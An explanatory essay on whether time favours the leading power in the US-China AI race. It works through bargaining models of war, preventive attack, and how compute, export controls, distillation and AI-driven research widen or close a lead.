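# Does time favour the leader in an AI race? Why the leading power may prefer to wait and when its rival will not

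## What does it mean for the leader in an AI race to wait?

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than anyone else's. Today the term usually refers to the United States and China. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from the American policy institute RAND, predicts that the contest between them will intensify as the technology approaches human ability. The United States is the leading power and China the trailing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. In autumn 2026 the best American model scored 65 on one broad index and the best Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions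 are under threat as models may fall behind*.

If the leading power grows stronger relative to its rival every year, it has good reason to wait. It would probably win a fight today, but its chances would be better in three years, and a later bargain would come on better terms. The trailing power has the opposite incentive, because in three years it may be unable to defend or refuse what it can now. Nick Mulder, a scholar at Cornell, calls the now-or-never pressure on declining powers "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase that Prasad and Welch's *AI Race* applied to China's position in AI.

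### Three kinds of waiting

The word "wait" covers three separate choices, and the case for patience does not support all of them equally.

For the leading power, waiting means putting off a confrontation while continuing its own AI work at full speed. Washington might, for instance, demand that China shut its largest AI data centres and threaten force if China refuses. A leader that expects to be stronger later delays that ultimatum. Waiting appeals to the leader only because its AI work should strengthen its position in the meantime.

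The leading power can also put off a settlement, meaning an agreement with its rival on limits, inspections or the sharing of benefits. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States stay well ahead on the way to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks), then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would not go to war in the meantime. More recently, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Trump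 presented this as a refusal rather than a delay, but if the American lead grows, the practical result is much the same, with no deal now and a stronger American bargaining position in any later one.

Delaying a confrontation tends to reassure the trailing power, at least for the moment, but delaying a settlement tends to worry it, because the gap widens while that power has no promise to rely on. A leader can easily delay both, and Beijing may then see a rival that is quietly building up and refuses to bind itself.

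Slowing one's own AI development is different because it reduces the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called not for a halt but for pacing, which means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He also set a limit, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*: if democracies slow down by more than the length of their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

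If American labs had a seven-month lead and worked at half speed for a year while Chinese labs kept their old pace, the Americans would make six months' worth of progress and the Chinese twelve, cutting the lead to one month. This probably overstates the loss, because Chinese labs learn a good deal from American models and a slower leader leaves them less to learn from, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains. The same article distinguishes slowing development from delaying release, where a lab keeps building but holds back a finished model for testing. A release delay changes what the public sees but not how fast capabilities grow.

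Different people also make these choices. A president can decide not to issue an ultimatum, but private companies mostly set the speed of development. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Amodei could commit Anthropic alone to admitting outside evaluators, but he expects that some forms of coordination between American companies would need government support because of legal obstacles. A leading power can therefore wait in one respect and hurry in another, and the United States is close to that position in late 2026. Washington rejects international rules and the labs build very quickly, while export controls on advanced chips already put some pressure on China.

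### Measuring a lead, and what it might lead to

Analysts measure a lead either as time or as a ratio. As time, it is the number of months the trailing power needs to reach the leader's current position. As a ratio, it is how many times more capable, or better supplied, the leader is. The same lead can look small on one measure and large on the other. Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, but the United States has roughly sixteen times as much compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems.

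A lead can also stay the same in months while growing in relative capability. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *d* months. A leader that is *t* months ahead is then 2^(*t*/*d*) times as capable as its rival. With a six-month lead and capability doubling every twelve months, the ratio is about 1.4. If progress speeds up so that capability doubles every three months, the same lead gives a ratio of 4. A trailing power that counted only months would miss that its capability relative to the leader's had fallen by almost two-thirds. A compounding lead is one that grows because being ahead speeds up further progress, as would happen if the best AI systems did the research for their own successors.

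Arguments about where such a lead might end often refer to two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks. A single system that could do the work of a good accountant, a good chemist and a good translator, and learn most other desk jobs, would count. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, so the best human scientists would compare with it roughly as chess masters now compare with chess programs. As of 2026, the Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. When Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States leads the world in superintelligence (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026),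 he was referring to the AI that exists now.

A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to get one's way against every rival and to keep that position indefinitely. A state would have one if it could destroy every enemy missile launcher and submarine, shoot down any missiles that survived, and stop anyone from ever catching up. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 fell short, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Analysts disagree about whether AI could give a state such an advantage, but the fear that the leader will gain one gives the trailing power its strongest motive to hurry.

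That haste could take the form of a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Mulder's example is Japan, whose leaders saw a window of opportunity in late 1941 because they judged that their dependence on the United States would only increase. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike, as when it bombs missile launchers after seeing crews prepare them for firing. Writers on AI often blur the two. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe a state that considers a "preemptive strike" because it fears its rival is close to building a superweapon. The rival has no attack under way, so the strike would be preventive. The difference affects what the leader can do, because evidence that no attack is coming this week should calm a state that is thinking of pre-emption but does little for one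 that fears its position five years from now.

### What the two powers want and know

Theorists usually treat each state as a single decision-maker that wants above all to avoid ending up at the other's mercy. It would also rather lead than trail, and it prefers peace to war so long as peace leaves it safe. These assumptions do not settle how hard it will race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a contest for superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, because the dangers are so great that each state would hold back if it believed the other would too. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly gives conditions under which a moratorium serves a state's own interest.

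Which structure applies depends on whether a government fears uncontrolled AI or defeat more. If it thinks uncontrolled AI would be at least as bad as defeat, it has a reason to stop when its rival stops. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, expect that some officials would consider defeat worse. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

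The simple argument for patience also assumes that both sides know who is ahead and how the gap is changing, but they know this only roughly. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their strongest systems in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. Each power may also have broken into the other's networks undetected.

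Beliefs about the lead can differ widely from measurements of it. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Many of them still saw China as catching up, although Chinese models had consistently trailed in evaluations over the previous year. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, who put the lead at "only six to nine months" and concluded that every month counts. A power's patience depends on the trend it expects, so a leader that believes its lead is shrinking will feel the pressure that the theory assigns to its rival, whether or not the belief is true.

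### Is it a race?

American officials readily call AI development a race. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins". Critics reply that the United States is largely racing alone. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story of a race with China to 2017 and describes how technology companies used it to argue against regulation and for defence contracts. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes the contrast in its title, and analysts at Brookings say Chinese developers are racing along other lines and talk much less about AGI as a turning point in history. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened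 its own controls on chip sales to China.

Others think that this underrates Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese state builds the computing centres and sets the standards while companies such as Alibaba pursue the breakthroughs. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Official Chinese statements emphasise cooperation instead. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", in Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). The country's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called for joint development and governance with the United States in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Such statements are weak evidence about what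 Chinese labs are doing, because a state that is behind gains from rules that would bind the leader, whatever it is building at home.

Arbel and Tokson object, more basically, that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. Knowledge leaks, rivals copy, and a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. They also worry that calling the competition a race helps to create one, since each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more. Prasad and Welch had already answered the objection about the finish line by distinguishing definite races, such as a marathon, from indefinite ones, such as the contest between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914. Neither navy could secure an irreversible edge, but both feared falling behind at any moment. An indefinite race is enough to make a leader patient and its rival nervous, since this requires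 only that the two powers care about their relative strength and expect it to change. But fear of an irreversible loss does require a finish line, and the only one that Arbel and Tokson can find is for one power to use its advantage to disable the other permanently.

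## Why can a growing lead make delay the better choice?

A growing lead gives a state a reason to wait only if greater strength later will bring it something it cannot get now. Political scientists usually explain the link between strength and gains by treating war as a kind of bargaining. The standard account, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the puzzle that wars are costly, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever terms the war finally produces. Fearon showed that, under fairly weak assumptions, there is always some division of the disputed thing that both sides prefer to war.

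In Fearon's illustration, two people are dividing $100. They keep whatever split they agree on, but either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls this set of acceptable deals the bargaining range. If one person's chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, fighting becomes worth $50 to that person and $10 to the other, so the range shifts and the stronger person can now expect between $50 and $90.

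In both versions, each side's share depends on what it could expect from a fight, even though nobody fights. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to AI with two imaginary countries. If Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville, both are better off when Weakville hands over about 80 per cent of what they would have fought over. So a state that expects better odds next year can also expect a better settlement then. Fearon adds that such a state does not want to be attacked while it is still relatively weak, so it has another reason to prefer a quiet year.

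### A worked example

Suppose the two powers dispute something that yields a benefit worth 1 a year, such as a territory or the right to set the terms on which both countries buy advanced chips. Each year's benefit counts for 0.9 of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). A war would give the winner everything for good, but it would also permanently destroy a fifth of the benefit. This set-up follows Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), in which two rivals divide a stream of benefits and either can start such a war. As in Fearon's model, the power that is growing stronger makes the offers, and the other accepts or fights.

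If the trailing power would win a war with probability 0.4, fighting is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 a year to it. The least it will accept is therefore 0.32, which leaves the leader with 0.68. War is worth only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year to the leader, so it gains 0.2 a year by settling. This is the amount the war would have destroyed, and the leader keeps all of it because it makes the offers.

Now suppose that AI improves the leader's armed forces so much that the trailing power's chance of winning a war falls to 0.3 next year. Fighting will then be worth 0.24 a year to the trailing power, so the leader can get 0.76 a year in a settlement. A settlement today is worth a total of 6.8 to the leader. A settlement next year will be worth 7.6 at that point, or 6.84 discounted to today. Waiting is therefore slightly better for the leader, even if it receives nothing in the meantime.

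Waiting is harder to justify when the lead grows more slowly. If the trailing power's chance falls only to 0.39, the leader can settle for 0.688 next year, which is worth about 6.19 today. That is 0.61 less than it could get by settling now, so waiting is better only if the leader already receives more than about 0.61 a year under the existing arrangement. A leader that currently holds half the benefit should settle at once, even though its lead is growing.

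The general condition compares what a year's delay costs with what it gains. Let *s* be the leader's yearly share if it settles now, *s′* its share if it settles next year, *m* what it receives while it waits, and *w* the weight of next year relative to this one. Waiting a year pays when

*s* − *m* < [*w* / (1 − *w*)] × (*s′* − *s*)

The left side is the income the leader gives up this year by not settling. The right side is today's value of better terms in every later year. With *w* at 0.9 the multiplier is 9, so the leader should wait if a year's delay improves its permanent share by more than a ninth of the income it gives up. The share *s* depends on the odds in a war. It equals 1 minus the product of the trailing power's chance of winning and the fraction of the benefit that survives the fighting.

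Impatience considerably weakens the case for waiting. If next year counts for only 0.8 of this year, the multiplier drops from 9 to 4, and even the large fall in the trailing power's chances, from 0.4 to 0.3, makes waiting worthwhile only if the leader already receives more than 0.36 a year. A president who wants a signed agreement before an election is impatient in this sense. Who makes the offers matters less. If the trailing power made them, the leader would get only its war value, 0.48 this year and 0.56 next year, and would still gain by waiting a year.

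The leader can apply the same test each year. Suppose it receives 0.5 a year while it waits, and the trailing power's chance of winning falls from 0.4 to 0.3, then to 0.25, then to 0.23. In the first year the leader gives up 0.18 by waiting and gains 0.72. In the second it gives up 0.26 and gains 0.36. In the third it would give up 0.30 and gain only about 0.14, so it settles, although its lead is still growing. As the available terms improve, the leader gives up more by waiting, and as its lead grows more slowly, it gains less, so delay eventually stops being worthwhile.

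### What the example assumes

The example assumes that a signed settlement binds both sides. If the leader could sign today and reopen the deal next year, it would have no reason to delay, because it could get 0.68 now and demand 0.76 later. A trailing power that foresees this may not want to sign. This is the commitment problem that Fearon uses to explain preventive war.

The two powers also have to agree on the odds. If both people in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would demand at least $80 and no split could satisfy them both. Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any disagreement must come from something one side knows and the other does not. This can easily happen with AI, because capability is hard to measure from outside. Delaney notes that satellites can show the size of a rival's data centres but not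 which algorithms run inside.

Fearon's other two assumptions are that governments do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the disputed thing can be divided. Revenue, chips and inspection rights can be divided, but sole control of a decisive strategic advantage cannot. Powell argues that two sides could still make a deal over an indivisible prize, since both would do better to draw lots than to fight if the draw gave each the same chance of winning as a war would. The difficulty is getting the loser to honour the result.

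The assumption that settlements follow the odds of winning a war is the one that fits the United States and China least well, because both have nuclear weapons. Fearon has since argued, in an essay for the RAND collection, that this changes how countries bargain. He compares conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win, whereas a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. How much each side cares about the issue then matters at least as much as its conventional strength. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside the American one. The far larger American arsenal has given Washington no noticeable ability to make Kim Jong Un's government give up its weapons programme.

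If Fearon is right, an AI lead could double without changing what the trailing power would accept. In the example, the 0.4 and the leader's best settlement of 0.68 would both stay the same, so a leader that now receives less than 0.68 would gain nothing by waiting. The objection is strong for disputes over survival or territory, where either side might credibly raise the nuclear risk. It is weaker for disputes over chip exports or technical standards. Nobody would go to nuclear war over those, and the alternative to a deal is continued economic competition, where a growing AI lead should matter more directly.

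### Other reasons for delay

A leader may gain from waiting even if its bargaining position never improves, because a postponed war may never happen. In the example, war destroys a fifth of a benefit worth 10, a loss of 2. Delaying the war by a year reduces the expected loss by 0.2 even if the war still happens, because the loss starts a year later. If the quarrel also has a one-in-four chance of fading during that year, the reduction rises to 0.65.

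Delay also gives the leader time to learn before it does something it cannot undo. Suppose an irreversible step, such as issuing an ultimatum or deploying a powerful new system, is worth 10 to the leader if its judgement of the situation is correct and −6 if it is not. With even chances, acting now is worth 2 on average. If waiting a year would show whether its judgement is correct, the leader could act only in the good case. If a gain of 10 a year from now is worth 9 today, waiting is worth 4.5 on average, which is more than acting now.

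The draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states racing to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state either builds and uses the technology or waits to understand it better. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that starts behind may catch up with or overtake the leader while the leader studies. The leader should therefore wait only if what it learns is worth that risk.

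Rivals do not always understand each other better with more time. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the main danger lies in a long ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would end the guessing sooner. This is a stronger objection to a leader slowing its own AI work in order to learn than to one putting off a settlement while developing AI at full speed, since the latter does not lengthen the ambiguous period.

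### When patience pays

The argument for delay depends on the lead growing, and it is disputed whether AI leads do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it possible that a small American lead would compound into a much larger one. Anthropic (2026), in *2028*, argues more confidently that an advantage in compute leads to better algorithms and then to a durable lead in AI. It claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten chip controls and stop Chinese labs from copying American models, but warns that this opportunity may not last. Anthropic describes a lead as a prerequisite for favourable terms with authoritarian states, and expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the American advantage is large. This is the bargaining argument for delay applied to AI, though it comes from a company that would benefit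 commercially from the controls it recommends.

No government can be sure of the trend, so whether to wait depends on how confident the leader is that its lead will grow. Suppose again that it receives 0.5 a year while it waits, and that the trailing power's chance of winning will either fall from 0.4 to 0.3 or rise to 0.5. The leader could then settle next year for 0.76 in the good case but only 0.60 in the bad one. Waiting is the better bet only if the leader puts the chance of the good case above about 63 per cent.

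Delay also requires that the leader find its present position tolerable. The United States probably meets this condition in late 2026, because it is ahead and nothing obliges it to settle quickly. But holding a favourable position costs money. Powell notes that many models of war leave out the expense of deterring an attack year after year, and that a state may prefer to fight if this expense exceeds the expected cost of removing the threat. The same expense can make a leader prefer to settle. A leader that receives 0.65 a year but spends 0.1 guarding its position is left with 0.55, which is too little to justify waiting in the slow version of the example.

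Finally, waiting is the better choice only if the rival is unlikely to attack in the meantime. If the trailing power's chance is about to fall to 0.3 and the leader receives 0.5 while it waits, a peaceful year followed by a settlement is worth 7.34 to the leader, compared with 6.8 for settling now. An attack during that year would leave it with 4.8, so settling now is better once the risk of attack passes about 21 per cent. If a war would also do the leader harm outside the dispute equal in value to the whole prize, such as the destruction of some of its cities, and the terms on offer stay the same, the tolerable risk falls to about 4 per cent. Between nuclear powers, then, a fairly small chance of attack can make waiting the worse choice even when it would bring considerably better terms.

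For several reasons, a trailing power might not attack while the leader waits. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it, which lowers the risk that they will start a preventive war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence) adds that China may expect to follow closely behind, perhaps by stealing American models, and so see no need to strike. In both cases the trailing power is calm because it does not see the trend that the leader sees.

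### Who wants delay?

Each power acts on its own forecast, so there are four combinations.

| The leader expects its lead to | The trailing power expects that lead to | Who wants delay |
|---|---|---|
| grow | shrink | both |
| shrink | shrink | the trailing power |
| shrink | grow | neither |
| grow | grow | the leader |

When each power thinks that time is on its own side, both are content to wait, though at least one of them is wrong and the calm may end when it finds out. Two governments that both expect to be stronger in five years have a reason to keep the peace until then, whereas two that are both sure they would win a war today may find no deal that satisfies them.

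If both powers expect the lead to shrink, the leader is the one in a hurry. *Before parity*, published in the online magazine China Books Review, offered advice for a leader in this position. It urged Washington to use a summit with China to settle principles for competition in AI. One was a defensive catch-up period whenever a new model passes a set threshold above the state of the art. Another was a promise that Beijing would show the same restraint if one of its models surpassed America's. That promise is most useful to a leader that thinks it could lose its lead, and it is easier to obtain while the United States still has something to offer in return.

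When neither power wants delay, each fears worse terms later and so should be willing to concede more for a deal today. A quick agreement may therefore be possible. If the talks fail, though, both have a reason to act before their position gets worse.

The most important case for the argument about AI is when both powers expect the lead to grow, because the leader then wants to wait and its rival wants to act soon. Better information would not remove the conflict, since the trailing power is in a hurry because it has read the trend correctly. Peaceful behaviour by the leader would not reassure it much either. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive leader could also behave peacefully until it was strong enough to do as it liked. Faster growth in the lead strengthens both the leader's reason to wait and the rival's fear. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve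 their successors, would give the leader its best reason to wait, and Rendall and colleagues think that clear signs of one would make a rival especially likely to risk nuclear war. In the worked example, the two powers have the same threshold. If the trailing power's chance of winning is going to fall below about 0.306 next year, the leader would wait even if it received nothing in the meantime, and the trailing power would rather fight now than accept any offer that it could trust the leader to keep.

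## Does a lead in AI grow or shrink with time?

The leader's reason to wait and its rival's reason to hurry both depend on expecting the lead to grow. Whether it does depends partly on how it is measured, because a lead that stays the same in months can grow as a ratio when progress speeds up. Suppose both powers double their AI capability every six months and the follower is six months behind, so the leader is always twice as capable. If the leader then finds a way to double every month, and the follower finds it six months later, the follower is still six months behind but the leader is now 64 times as capable.

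If the follower never finds the faster method, it can be where the leader was six months ago and still need three years, at its old pace, to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, here six months, from the forward-looking gap, here three years, which depends on things like talent and how much each side's own AI speeds up its research. Nearly all published estimates of the American lead measure the backward-looking gap, so they do not show how long catching up would take.

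### A follower that learns

Followers also copy, and copying limits how far a lead can grow. Suppose the leader's capability grows at a rate *a* per year. The follower's grows at its own rate *b*, plus *m* times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two. The number *m* measures how quickly the follower absorbs what the leader already knows. When the two are level there is nothing to absorb, and the extra term is zero. As the leader draws away, the follower has more to copy and speeds up, until both grow at the same rate. At that point the log of the ratio has settled at

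(*a* − *b*) / *m*

If the leader's growth rate is 1.4 a year and the follower's is 1.0, the leader doubles its capability about every six months and the follower, left to itself, about every eight. With *m* equal to 1, the log of the ratio between them settles at 0.4, so the leader is about 1.5 times as capable. The leader takes about 3.4 months to grow by that much, so the follower stays about 3.4 months behind. A power that is worse at research can therefore stay a fixed distance behind the leader indefinitely. The table shows how this gap changes with the numbers.

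| Leader's rate | Follower's own rate | *m* | Ratio settles at | Lag settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.4 months |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 6.9 months |
| 2.8 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.4 months |
| 2.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 6.0 | 7.7 months |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | never settles | never settles |

Halving the speed at which the follower learns from the leader eventually doubles the lag, but a lag of 3.4 months would reach only 4.8 months after a year. A leader that shuts off copying should therefore expect to wait a long time for the full benefit. If both powers' own rates double, the lag stays the same and the ratio rises. If only the leader speeds up, the lag and the ratio both rise. The ratio can rise without limit, but the lag can never settle above 1/*m* years, which is twelve months when *m* is 1. When the follower learns nothing from the leader, the lag grows by 3.4 months every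 year and the ratio by about half.

A ceiling on progress, by contrast, eventually narrows the gap between rivals. Suppose capability follows an S-shaped curve, doubling every six months at first and flattening as it nears a maximum, with the follower six months behind on the same curve. When the leader has reached 1 per cent of the maximum, the follower is at half a per cent. When the leader is at 50 per cent, the follower is at 33, and when the leader is at 99, the follower is at 98, though still six months behind. A leader that expects such a ceiling would do best to bargain before the curve flattens.

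### When AI does the research

The usual argument that a lead in AI grows with time is that AI now helps to build AI. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives early examples in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). AI systems have found better training algorithms and a faster way to multiply matrices, and they help write the code for new systems and run experiments to improve them. Ord warns that this feedback would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

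Economists often write the feedback as d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is capability, *k* is a constant, and *r* sets how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. If two powers both obey this equation and one starts with twice the other's capability, the ratio between them depends on *r*. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays at 2. If *r* is 0.5, returns diminish, and the ratio shrinks to about 1.1 by the time the follower has grown 36-fold. If *r* is 2, the ratio reaches 6 by the time the follower has grown by two-thirds. In every case the follower reaches each of the leader's levels after the same lag. Feedback widens the ratio only if *r* is above 1, and it widens the lag only if the follower cannot start the same feedback loop.

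The dispute is therefore about *r*. Ord starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which research output rises with the number of researchers raised to a power λ. This power is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A second number, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers is the available compute multiplied by how efficiently the systems run on it. Each efficiency gain then also adds researchers, and *r* becomes 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If β is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

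According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), studies of earlier progress in software and AI algorithms estimate that better technology did not speed up discovery enough for growth to accelerate by itself. The estimates leave open whether it would if AI took over the researchers' work. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a similar threshold, at which the gain from feedback just offsets the growing difficulty of research. Passing it amplifies small gains for a while but does not guarantee endless growth. As research gets faster, delays inside the feedback loop become the limit.

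Ord focuses on these delays, and calls the time each step of a feedback loop takes the generation time. In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of doubling computing speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. This requires the steps to keep getting shorter without any lower limit, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that the steps in real loops can shrink towards zero. A better way of training the next model takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential for a period, but it cannot reach infinity.

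Ord describes a plausible sequence in which progress starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over more of the work, continues for a while as a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally flattens near some ceiling. For two powers six months apart, with doubling times of six months at human speed and one month at machine speed, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would start at 2, climb to 64 and then fall back towards 1. The follower would be most exposed when the ratio peaks and would have little to fear once it nears 1.

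This assumes that both powers meet the same ceiling, which they may not. The possible limits Ord lists include those of algorithms, hardware and training data, and of how much intelligence a given quantity of resources can yield. If the ceiling depends on compute, the power with more chips would level off higher and keep an advantage.

Ord also argues that most such models track efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. More labour of the same kind may not produce better work in fields where nobody can score the answers cleanly. For example, a leader could be 64 times as efficient and still not be much better at judging an adversary's intentions.

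Test results do not settle whether the loop has begun to compound. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this ability gained only 6 points a year. But Ord points out that steady growth on one scale may be exponential on another. Chess programs improve steadily in rating points, for example, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord adds that nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether a process will explode.

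### What widens the lead

Compute is the largest American advantage, but estimates of its size depend on whether one counts what the best labs can use, what is in the country or what its companies own. The sixteenfold figure comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. According to ChinaTalk, it compares the leading labs on each side and includes the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts total American capacity at roughly seven times China's. Segal puts the American share of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, a ratio of five. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time.

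The Institute for Progress also estimated, from how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, that a sixteenfold compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months. At that rate, Wang's sevenfold advantage would produce a lead of about nine months. Even if the American advantage grew from sixteenfold to thirty-twofold, the lead would lengthen by only about three months.

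The American lead will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. The share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that compute costs Chinese companies around 60 per cent more than it would without sanctions, and that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. From these figures it forecasts that the gap will stay the same size. The two estimates measure different things, since Epoch's covers what Huawei makes and not what Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle.

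Revenue can widen a lead, because a better model earns more money, which buys more chips for the next model. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. American private investment in AI has also risen. The 2026 edition of the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put it at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), compared with $109 billion in 2024. But this effect may weaken. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as factories produce new ones.

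AI researchers go where there are more chips and money. Qian cites research that tracked 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and a shortage of compute leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas. However, 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top graduates are staying in China to work. Qian argues that any loss of talent would be too slow to change the lead within the period that matters for a slowdown.

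Export controls add to the advantage in compute, though it took Washington years to enforce them well. In the autumn of 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the Beijing company also known as Z.ai, has delayed its releases as a result. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* explains why years of controls did not prevent competitive Chinese models. Controls affect a whole industry more than a single training run. A country short of chips can still concentrate them on one model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers. So the gap between the two countries' best models probably understates the gap between their industries. The shortage should be more apparent in research that needs many experiments, as automated research would.

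### What closes it

The Institute for Progress would expect chips alone to produce a lead of 13 months, but the actual lead has stayed at about half that. The institute attributes the difference, which it estimates at about 6.5 months, to distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. ChinaTalk suspects that trailing labs gain a little more than this, because they can also use methods that others have already proved and buy training data far more cheaply a few months later.

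Published methods and open discussion help followers even when nobody copies a model directly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Learning that something works may help followers most, because they then put serious effort into it. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, the following January.

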